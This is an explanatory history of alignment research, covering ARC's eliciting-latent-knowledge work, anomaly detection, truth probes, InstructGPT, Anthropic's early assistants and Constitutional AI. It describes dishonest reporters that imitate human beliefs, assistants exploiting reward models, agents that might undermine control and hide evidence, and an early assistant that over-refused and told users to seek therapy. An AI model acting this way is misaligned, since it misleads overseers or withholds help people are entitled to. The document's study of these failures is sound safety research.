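ARC studied the problem as a game between two roles. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which that training could produce a dishonest reporter. The builder then either shows that the situation makes no sense or proposes something else. Even an unlikely situation counts if the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer that it knows is wrong.

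ARC was this strict because it feared that methods suited to human-level AI would fail soon after AI passed that level, with little warning and no time to find new ones. Working on paper also let ARC discard bad ideas without waiting for experiments. But one far-fetched counterexample can rule out a method that would have worked on every system anyone actually builds.

ARC kept its examples simple by assuming that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which ones affect which others. Real neural networks are much messier, but Christiano and his co-authors argued that a method that fails in the simple case is unlikely to work in a messier one.

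### Giving the labellers more knowledge

One family of strategies tries to find labels that the human simulator would get wrong. For example, a trusted operator could run the vault and try to fool human observers. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator knows what happened and supplies the label, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer.

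The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter passes every test the operator can set, but it fails when the vault's AI uses a trick that depends on physics no human knows, such as a way to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

So the builder gives the operator AI assistants, trained by debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling, to extend what people understand. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants honestly report what they find. The breaker can still object that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than doing science. Christiano and his co-authors compared a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why each protein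 folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train. ARC wanted a method that needed only slightly more resources than training the original system, and under that limit the assistants might never catch up with the predictor.

The builder's last attempt is imitative generalisation, the method Christiano had been exploring at OpenAI. It searches directly for the change in a person's picture of the world that would give the best predictions. But the best picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case the person would have an excellent model of the vault but not know how to interpret it.

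This argument explains why Christiano moved on from the methods he had helped to invent. He had looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and by 2021 he thought the most severe were those that would remain even if both methods worked. The argument shows that a model could know things its assistants cannot explain, but it includes no estimate of how often this will happen. Debate might be enough if it is rare.

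### Penalising a reporter for how it works

Another family of strategies keeps the same labels and examines how the reporter reaches its answers. The human simulator needs the finished footage to predict what a viewer will think, while the direct translator can use facts that the predictor computes earlier. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and covers the camera with a fake screen, which rips an hour later. The predictor works through these events in order, so the translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the rip to predict whether a viewer would notice.

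The builder therefore penalises the reporter for the total computation that produced every part of the predictor it reads, and also for the reporter's own computation. Without the second penalty, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the computation itself.

The breaker then imagines a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter then says that the diamond is safe.

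Penalising complicated reporters fails in a similar way. A reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge gets more complicated as the predictor grows, while one that simulates a person does not, so the simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough. ARC had more hope for penalising computation time, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. ARC could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make this advantage decisive.

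### The prize contest

Christiano and his co-authors expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. They also offered outsiders prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies. In one round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest in March 2022, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in all.

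No entry solved ELK, but the prize money widened the search by drawing many people to try the builder's role of proposing solutions. In a separate post, a member of ARC restated proposals by four outside researchers and gave one or two counterexamples to each.

### Heuristic arguments

Later in 2022, ARC began working on a method that would not require the model to answer questions. If researchers could formally describe why a model usually predicts a diamond on the screen, they might be able to tell when it predicts one for some other reason.

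A mathematical proof would be the most reliable description, but nobody can prove much about a large neural network. ARC looked for something weaker, which it called a heuristic argument. Mark Xu explained the idea on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2023). Xu and Christiano had both worked on *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a paper on how to make such arguments precise.

Prime numbers provide an example. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the chances for N and N + 2 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be

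1/14 × 1/14 ≈ 0.5%

Whether N is prime and whether N + 2 is prime are not quite independent. If N is prime it is odd, so N + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate to about 1%. But N + 2 is then a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the estimate to about 0.8%. Each correction accounts for one connection between the two numbers and treats everything else as independent. The result suggests that twin primes never run out, but it isn't a proof, and someone could overturn it by finding another connection.

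A heuristic argument about a neural network would likewise treat its parts as independent except where someone has pointed out a connection. A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* described this approach as pointing at part of a system and saying "we are treating this as noise". The Alignment Research Center has described its focus as combining formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as intended, with mechanistic interpretability.

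### Detecting an unusual reason

In the vault, the predicted footage normally shows a diamond because the predictor represents a real diamond in front of a working camera. A heuristic argument would explain the footage by this mechanism. If a thief puts a picture over the lens, the footage looks the same, but the usual mechanism no longer explains it, so the method flags the footage as anomalous. ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection. Its attraction is that nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones or train a reporter to be honest.

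The method also creates a new difficulty, which Filan and Xu discussed, because an unusual mechanism can be harmless. A new light bulb or a second camera could also change how the diamond gets onto the screen, and an alarm that goes off at every change would be useless. The method needs a definition of "the same reason" loose enough to allow harmless changes and strict enough to detect a theft.

ARC has not found one. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers, speaking only for himself, wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He couldn't explain how the method would work and didn't think any of his colleagues could either. Many of them were still optimistic, but the project was "mostly on the back burner".

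### Outperforming random tests

ARC has since focused mainly on a more basic problem, predicting what a network will do from its structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why. Suppose a detector marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, and developers want to train the model until catastrophes almost never happen. They first need to know how often the model produces one. If the rate is once in 10^18 inputs, they will never find it by trying random inputs.

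Now suppose the detector fires only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Developers can estimate this with about three million tests, a million for each condition. Real networks will have much more complicated structure, but the example shows how much testing an explanation can save.

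ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates. It has no formal definition, but the idea is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and then 100 random inputs all produce a 1. An ordinary statistical estimate would now be 1. In a mechanistic estimate, those 100 inputs count as 1 and all the others count as 0 until someone explains the pattern. This seems perverse for most purposes, but it makes sense if the network might be behaving well only on the inputs its developers are likely to try.

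ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as random tests if they come with an explanation of the network's structure. In roughly the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the method should achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

This is the accuracy that random testing achieves on average with the same number of runs. For a network that outputs 0 or 1 about equally often, ε = 0.01 means 10,000 runs and an error of about half a percentage point. The conjecture as stated has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring good estimates for randomly chosen versions of the question.

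The explanation may be as long as the network itself, and no human has to understand it, because an algorithm processes it. Most interpretability research, by contrast, aims to give people a partial understanding of a network.

### What the estimates can do so far

ARC's clearest success is with a simple kind of network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights. Its method, cumulant propagation, uses the averages, spreads and correlations of the inputs to estimate the same quantities for the first layer, then repeats this for each layer until it reaches the output. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for wide networks this is more accurate than random testing, both in theory and in practice, although the method never runs the network. Christiano was one of the researchers.

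The full paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also says that ARC hopes to extend the result to estimates of any kind. Under this conjecture, which the authors call "bold", a mechanistic method could match any other way of estimating a quantity. It should then be possible to predict how often one chess program will beat another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths of each program's strategy.

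Random networks are a long way from that, because they have not learned anything. Training puts useful or dangerous structure into a network, and ARC has far fewer results on trained networks. In 2025 it had partial results for networks with two layers, only one of which was trained. In his talk *Low probability estimation* that October, Jacob Hilton, who had moved from OpenAI to ARC, described earlier experiments on small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple random testing did. But the 2026 review concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find a network's structure and use it.

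Finding the structure of a finished network may also be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals only what it does with each input. If a network's weights could hide its workings in this way, studying them would not uncover its structure. ARC therefore proposes to watch the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms. It expects this to take about as many resources as the training itself, which it considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

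Progress on these estimates is not yet progress on ELK. Developers can use them to predict how often a detector will fire, but a model smarter than the detector can produce catastrophic outputs that look harmless, just as the vault's AI can produce reassuring footage. ARC treats this as a separate problem. Its website links to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on this and other obstacles to the agenda. In 2026 ARC again sought help from outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of what random MLPs do.

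### Looking for truth inside language models

Other researchers studied ELK in experiments on existing models. A language model trained to continue text produces whatever is likely to come next, true or not. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)* gives the extreme example of a model that writes, in Danish, that it doesn't speak Danish.

Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt looked for a way around this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wrote each yes-or-no question out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's internal activity for both versions. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to turn that activity into a probability that the statement is true. The probe never saw the right answers. It only had to minimise

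(p_yes − [1 − p_no])² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one version is true. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 to one version and 0.2 to the other scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both scores 0.25.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly. These results suggested that a model can represent the truth internally while saying something false, and that researchers can find that truth without already knowing it.

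However, features other than truth can also satisfy the formula, as Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). A probe can rely on any feature of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". If it labels the "yes" version true for every question with a banana in it and the "no" version true for all the rest, it is perfectly consistent and confident, even though its labels don't depend on which answer is correct. In their experiments, probes did pick up random words that the researchers had added to the text. When the text included a character's opinion, a probe could end up tracking that opinion.

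That last failure is close to ARC's human simulator, since it reports what someone believes instead of what is true. ARC had anticipated the general problem in 2021, when it considered penalising reporters for inconsistent answers but noted that a dishonest reporter could learn to answer consistently. Even with better probes, researchers could score them only on questions whose answers they already know, and ELK matters most when they don't know the answer.

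This work continued despite these problems. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a language-model project that starts from ARC's report, and Burns became the lead author of OpenAI's study of weak-to-strong generalisation.

### METR, government and the OpenAI board

Alongside its theoretical work, ARC started a project called ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, to test whether AI models had dangerous abilities. The project later became METR, an independent organisation known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Christiano served as a technical adviser and board member but is no longer affiliated with it, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

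Paul Christiano also went to work for the US government, first at the US AI Safety Institute and then at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has evaluated advanced models there, including their abilities relevant to national security. His undated MATS profile, in his own words, describes him as both ARC's executive director and a technical adviser at the centre.

In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The Foundation says that, to limit the conflict of interest, his government work will exclude matters that concern OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

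In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he warned that these figures were rough and subjective. One of his reasons was that developers train AI agents to maximise reward, which might lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

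## InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistants compared

While ARC looked for methods that went beyond human feedback, OpenAI and Anthropic both used it to turn language models into assistants. OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Anthropic spent part of its first two years on an assistant that was meant to be useful and to refuse to do harm. Researchers at the two companies had worked together on the technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), before Anthropic split from OpenAI.

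### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3 learned to continue internet text, so it often continued an instruction instead of carrying it out. In one hand-picked example, OpenAI's researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with ideas for three other stories, while InstructGPT wrote the frog story.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they got from one to the other:

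1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trains to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors rank several of the model's answers from best to worst.
3. A reward model trains on the rankings until it gives higher scores to the answers that contractors prefer.
4. The imitation-trained model answers about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

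OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well they recognised harmful or sensitive material. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT. The contractors had to write the first prompts themselves, because customers rarely gave plain GPT-3 direct instructions.

Rankings are an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a contractor who ranks nine answers to one prompt has compared 36 pairs. But the pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples instead of the general preference. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together solved this and saved computation, because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

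In the last step, the model trains to maximise

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ × average of [log π_RL(z)]

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data. The first average is the formula that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries, the reward model's score minus the drift penalty. The second average is new. It rewards the model for still being able to predict ordinary text, and γ sets how much this counts.

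Ouyang and colleagues added that term because human feedback had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would lead developers to avoid safer models. The extra term removed most of the loss, though the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on a few tests. A stronger drift penalty worked less well. It lowered the model's reward considerably and never fully restored its test results.

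### What the contractors preferred

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Contractors preferred the smallest one's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better if its prompt includes some examples of instructions and good answers, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

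Much of the improvement came from the rankings, not just the demonstrations. Contractors chose InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate demonstrations. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should come entirely from the text in the prompt.

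InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there was no clear answer but that experts had several theories. They suspected that the training data contained few questions with false premises. They had also told contractors to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, which may have taught the model to hedge when it should have been direct.

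A more serious weakness was that InstructGPT usually did what users asked even if it could cause harm. During training, contractors put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about these, but the model had not been trained for that. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more when asked to be toxic.

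### Anthropic begins with a prompt

Anthropic's first paper on assistants, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), appeared three months before InstructGPT's. It defines an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues adopted this definition for InstructGPT. Amanda Askell is an author of both papers because she had worked on InstructGPT before she left OpenAI.

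Askell and colleagues first tried the simplest method they could think of, a long prompt. It contained 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, capable assistant, totalling about 4,600 words. A language model given this prompt and a new question tends to answer as the assistant would. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet models with the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour.

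A prompt that long takes up much of the text a model can read at once. The researchers therefore trained a second model, without the prompt, to match the predictions the first model made with it. They called this context distillation. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt made the small models worse at other tasks but had little effect on the large ones.

Askell and colleagues expected prompts to have limits. A model that imitates a helpful assistant may imply that it can book a flight, because a human assistant could. They wanted a model to be honest about what it knows and can do, and wrote that it is not enough to imitate "a seemingly humble and honest expert". ARC's report on ELK, published the same month, draws a similar distinction between translating a model's knowledge and simulating a human's beliefs.

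Anthropic's researchers also compared imitation with preference models, their name for reward models. Preference models recognised good answers much more accurately than models that had only imitated good examples when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. There was hardly any difference when an answer simply passed or failed, as with code and its tests. Preference models also needed fewer human comparisons if they first trained on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, where readers and editors had already shown which text they preferred.

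This work was relevant to amplification and debate, which Anthropic was not pursuing. Askell and colleagues pointed out that both methods use models to train or evaluate other models, so better preference models might make them more reliable too.

### Separate data for helpfulness and harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) followed in April. Crowdworkers talked to models with 52 billion parameters and saw two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help with anything they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

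Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, which gave them much more freedom than OpenAI gave its contractors. The researchers checked the quality of the crowdworkers' writing, not whether their choices were right. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, versus 77% in OpenAI's summary project and the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data from many conversations would make up for the noise in the crowdworkers' judgments.

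Anthropic kept its helpfulness and harmlessness data separate, so it could measure how much the two goals conflict. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at recognising the less harmful reply, since the most helpful answer to someone planning a robbery is also the most dangerous. A model trained only on harmlessness did worse than chance at recognising helpful replies. Models trained on a mixture of the data could recognise both, and larger models performed better despite the conflict.

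The researchers discovered a flaw in the harm data only during training. Because crowdworkers always chose the worse reply, their conversations got steadily worse and contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request. The assistant learned to score well just by refusing, and early versions advised users to seek therapy if they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted it to act more like a "hostage negotiator", who keeps talking and explains why the request is a bad idea. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests helped but did not completely solve the problem.

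### Retraining every week

To measure how a reward model becomes less reliable as an assistant improves, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained one preference model on each half. They trained an assistant to score highly on the first model and used the second as an independent check. The two models gave the assistant similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model scored it higher than the second did, so some of its apparent progress came from exploiting the first model's mistakes. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

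Anthropic's remedy was to keep collecting comparisons on its newest models. Each round went as follows:

1. Crowdworkers talk to the best assistants so far and compare their replies.
2. The researchers add these comparisons to the old ones and train a new preference model.
3. They train a new assistant with it, and crowdworkers start talking to that one.

This happened about once a week for five weeks and added 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness. The new data might have helped only because there was more of it, so the researchers also trained two assistants on the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One learned only from conversations with the earliest models, while the other learned from an equal mixture of early, intermediate and recent ones. Crowdworkers preferred the second. OpenAI could repeat its procedure in the same way, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came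 from models trained only on demonstrations.

Frequent retraining may have reduced the need for a drift penalty. Anthropic's penalty was a measure of drift multiplied by just 0.001. That measure was usually below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the assistant's score by less than 0.1 points. Under the reward-model formula, a 0.1-point difference between two answers raises the predicted preference for the higher-scoring one from 50% to about 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought they might not have needed the penalty.

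### Effects on capability

OpenAI had to add a term to its training objective to limit the alignment tax, the drop in performance on standard language tests that can follow training on human feedback. Bai and colleagues found that human feedback lowered their small models' scores on such tests, but raised the scores of their 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models when the tests gave no examples. When the tests included examples, the large models did about as well as before.

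They found the same pattern in models trained to write Python, even though the human feedback contained almost no code. But the gains were modest, and a suitable prompt improved the original code model slightly more. The small models may also have been at a disadvantage because nearly all the comparisons involved replies from the largest ones. Bai and colleagues still thought that researchers with only small models could easily draw the wrong conclusions about alignment, which was a reason for a safety-minded company to work with large ones.

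| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistants of 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make GPT-3 follow instructions, and test alignment methods on models with real customers | Build a general assistant on which to study and compare alignment methods |
| Data | Contractors' demonstrations and rankings, mostly for customers' prompts | A written prompt, then crowdworkers' comparisons for helpfulness and harm |
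| Good behaviour | Doing what the user intends, with helpfulness first during training | Being helpful, honest and harmless, as crowdworkers understood the words |
| Deployment | OpenAI's commercial API | An interface for crowdworkers and researchers |
| Authors | OpenAI's Alignment team under Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, with four members of the old Reflection team | Anthropic staff, including Askell, Dario Amodei, Olah, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown |

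Most of these differences come from the companies' situations, not from competing theories of alignment. OpenAI had paying customers, whose prompts showed what people wanted from a model. Anthropic had no such prompts and paid people to talk with its model, so it could also ask them to attack it. InstructGPT also continued the work on the commercial GPT-3 that Christiano, a co-author of the paper, had described in his 2020 hiring post.

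### Errors that people miss

Neither assistant solved the problem that debate and amplification address. Anthropic's researchers tested their preference model on two replies they had written to a question about American presidential elections. In one, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a Google search. In the other, it explained the Electoral College fluently but gave the wrong number of electors. The preference model strongly favoured the second reply.

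In another test, the assistant explained the origin of the word "gaol" and made small mistakes that most readers would not notice without a reference book. Bai and colleagues concluded that once errors are this subtle, training no longer penalises them properly, and the model may have an incentive to do something other than what people want. They therefore doubted that human feedback was the best way to make models honest. Ouyang and colleagues were thinking of the same limit when they described human feedback as a building block for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling.

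### Constitutional AI

In December 2022 Anthropic replaced much of the human feedback about harm with feedback from a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote a short list of principles in ordinary language, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

In the first stage, a model improves its own answers. It begins as an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it will usually go along with a harmful request:

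1. A user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app that supposedly does this.
2. A written instruction tells the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. It writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
3. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. It now advises the user not to do it, because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and could get the user into legal trouble.
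4. The researchers pair the original question with the new reply and discard the old one.

The model critiqued and revised its reply to each prompt four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from 16. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh language model to give the revised replies directly, and included examples of ordinary helpful answers in the training. They used about 183,000 harmful prompts; people wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest.

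The second stage resembles the training of the earlier assistant, except that a model does the comparing:

1. The assistant from the first stage writes two replies to a harmful prompt.
2. Another model, the feedback model, reads a principle, such as choosing what a wise and ethical person would say, and answers a multiple-choice question about which reply fits it better.
3. A preference model trains on these answers and on people's comparisons for helpfulness.
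4. The assistant trains by reinforcement learning to raise its score from the preference model.

The preference model is trained on the feedback model's confidence as well as its choice. If the feedback model gives reply A a probability of 0.6 and reply B 0.2, with the rest going to other words, the preference model is trained to give A a 75% probability of being better. In some runs the feedback model first wrote out its reasoning, which made it almost certain of every choice. The researchers then limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because the assistant otherwise learned to give extreme replies.

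### What the principles achieved

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than the one trained on human comparisons, and about as helpful. It hardly ever evaded a question, and when it refused a request, it usually explained why. But the comparison was not quite equal, because Anthropic's new instructions for the test asked crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive answer, while the older assistant had been trained on data that rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement therefore came from a better description of what Anthropic wanted.

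Written principles made such a change easier. When too much training led the assistant to scold users or tell them repeatedly that they were valued, Bai and colleagues could add a principle against overreacting instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons. A list of principles is also easier for outsiders to read than a large collection of people's choices. But the researchers admitted that they had chosen the principles rather informally and that more people should help write them in future.

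The critiques in Constitutional AI added little for large models, which did almost as well when they rewrote a reply without one. The critiques were also often inaccurate. In one example, the model had already replaced its advice on shoplifting with a sensible refusal, but then criticised itself for discussing the law in a way that might upset young children, although nobody had mentioned a child. A poor critique does little damage in Constitutional AI if the next version of the reply is still better, whereas a false criticism from OpenAI's self-critiquing models could mislead the person reading it.

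### How it differs from amplification and debate

Bai and colleagues described Constitutional AI as a way to "scale supervision", cited both the amplification and debate proposals, and thanked Christiano for discussions. All three methods use AI to help judge AI. In Constitutional AI, a person who writes 16 principles can influence hundreds of thousands of judgements.

The methods differ in how they handle answers that are hard to judge. Suppose an assistant writes a long report with one false step. In amplification, the overseer would divide the report into parts and have a model check each one. In debate, an opponent would earn a reward for finding the false step. In Constitutional AI, one model reads the whole report and judges it. If it misses the error, the preference model learns from the mistaken judgment, and nothing in the process rewards finding the error.

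Constitutional AI works well for harmful requests because a model, like most people, can usually recognize a reply that explains how to commit a crime. The experiments did not test answers that people can't check, and Bai and colleagues offered no argument that the method would remain reliable for such answers. They wrote that AI supervision could work for powerful systems if the supervisor's abilities keep pace with the system's and the supervisor stays aligned. Amplification and debate are attempts to meet those conditions, which Constitutional AI assumes.

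By 2026 OpenAI also used a long written description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, first published in 2024. It emphasises whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business customer and a user want different things. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its assistant, Claude. It explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour and leaves more to the model's judgement, with a small number of fixed prohibitions. Both companies now combined written principles with human feedback, so their approaches differed in emphasis.

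### Safety research or product development?

Critics argue that all this work did more for AI products than for safety. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how people who had proposed amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling ended up doing engineering on human feedback. The researcher thinks a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same engineering.

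The essay links this work to ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI. ChatGPT took ideas from InstructGPT and, according to a former colleague of the author, much of its design from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. Several safety-minded researchers had joined the WebGPT project partly because a model that can look things up might be more honest. The criticism applies to Anthropic's founders too. Dario Amodei had pushed for larger language models at OpenAI, in part because he wanted models that could discuss human values with people.

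Christiano has defended his part in this. The essay quotes him as saying he thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if it had learned only from examples of good conversations. He also argued that holding back human feedback would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress faster and more abrupt once they noticed. The essay's author replies that this kind of argument can justify speeding up almost anything, since there is always some other bottleneck that might slow progress later.

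On the first point, the essay cites the small InstructGPT's win over the 175-billion-parameter model, which it says had learned from demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues describe the larger model as plain GPT-3, so that result doesn't separate the effect of demonstrations from that of human comparisons. Their 73% figure does separate the two, and it supports the critic's view that human comparisons made a noticeably better product, although it can't show how many people would have used ChatGPT without those comparisons.

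The researchers defended work on real models as alignment research. Ouyang and colleagues argued that improving current systems shows what works and what doesn't, while earlier alignment research had mostly been limited to theory, small artificial problems or public datasets. They conceded that this approach does not directly address problems that arise only with systems beyond human ability. Askell and colleagues thought researchers should tackle alignment directly now that general-purpose models existed. They argued that repeated failure would show researchers which problems were hardest and strengthen the case for caution in building larger models.

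Both sides can cite how little computation InstructGPT needed. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and contractors judged that training with human feedback improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. This is a good argument for spending money on alignment, but it also means that human feedback was one of the cheapest ways to make a language model more useful, so a company with no interest in safety would have wanted it too.

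The critics are right that the clearest gains were in helpfulness, but the work also taught researchers about faults people can recognise, such as invented facts, evasive answers and help with crimes. It taught them much less about errors that the contractors and crowdworkers could not see. The essay's author is not certain that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and objects mainly to how readily safety researchers accepted arguments for it. The split between OpenAI and Anthropic made little difference to that objection, because researchers at both companies gave much the same reasons for building better assistants.

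## OpenAI's superalignment programme and Anthropic's stated agenda

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan to use more than human feedback to align AI systems that outperform people. OpenAI meant to build an AI system that could do alignment research, and later gave itself four years to solve the core of the problem. Anthropic spread its effort over several approaches because it did not know how hard the problem would be. Both plans named debate, but only OpenAI's named amplification, and neither named eliciting latent knowledge.

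### OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu, describes a plan to train models with human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and train models to do alignment research.

Human feedback was already OpenAI's main technique, and InstructGPT had used about 20,000 hours of it. Leike and his co-authors did not expect it to be enough for AGI, because a model might learn to tell its evaluators what they wanted to hear. They wanted to help evaluators with recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification. Recursive reward modelling was their main direction, and they counted the book summaries and the self-critiquing models as examples of it. They were also preparing a set of programming tasks that people would find very hard to judge without help.

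The third part set OpenAI apart from ARC. ARC was looking for a method that would keep working however capable AI became. Leike and his co-authors thought such a method was probably very hard to find, and that nobody needed it yet. They argued as follows:

1. Alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to produce, especially with help from AI.
2. A system that does this research only needs human-level ability in the relevant fields, so it should be easier to align than a more general or more capable one.
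3. Language models are a good starting point because they have read a great deal about human values and do not pursue goals of their own when first trained.
4. People can therefore hand over more and more of the research and spend their time reviewing it, while each generation of AI helps to align the next.

The plan depends mostly on its first step, and OpenAI's own debate experiments had given a reason to doubt that step. Barnes and Christiano had found that a long argument can contain a flaw that even an expert opponent cannot locate, and a research paper can be a long argument. OpenAI also listed several ways the plan could fail, including that AI assistants might magnify small biases in the evaluation, and that the least capable model that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use. It also admitted that it was underinvested in robustness and interpretability. It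 had lost much of its interpretability research when Olah's group broke up.

### Four years and a fifth of the compute

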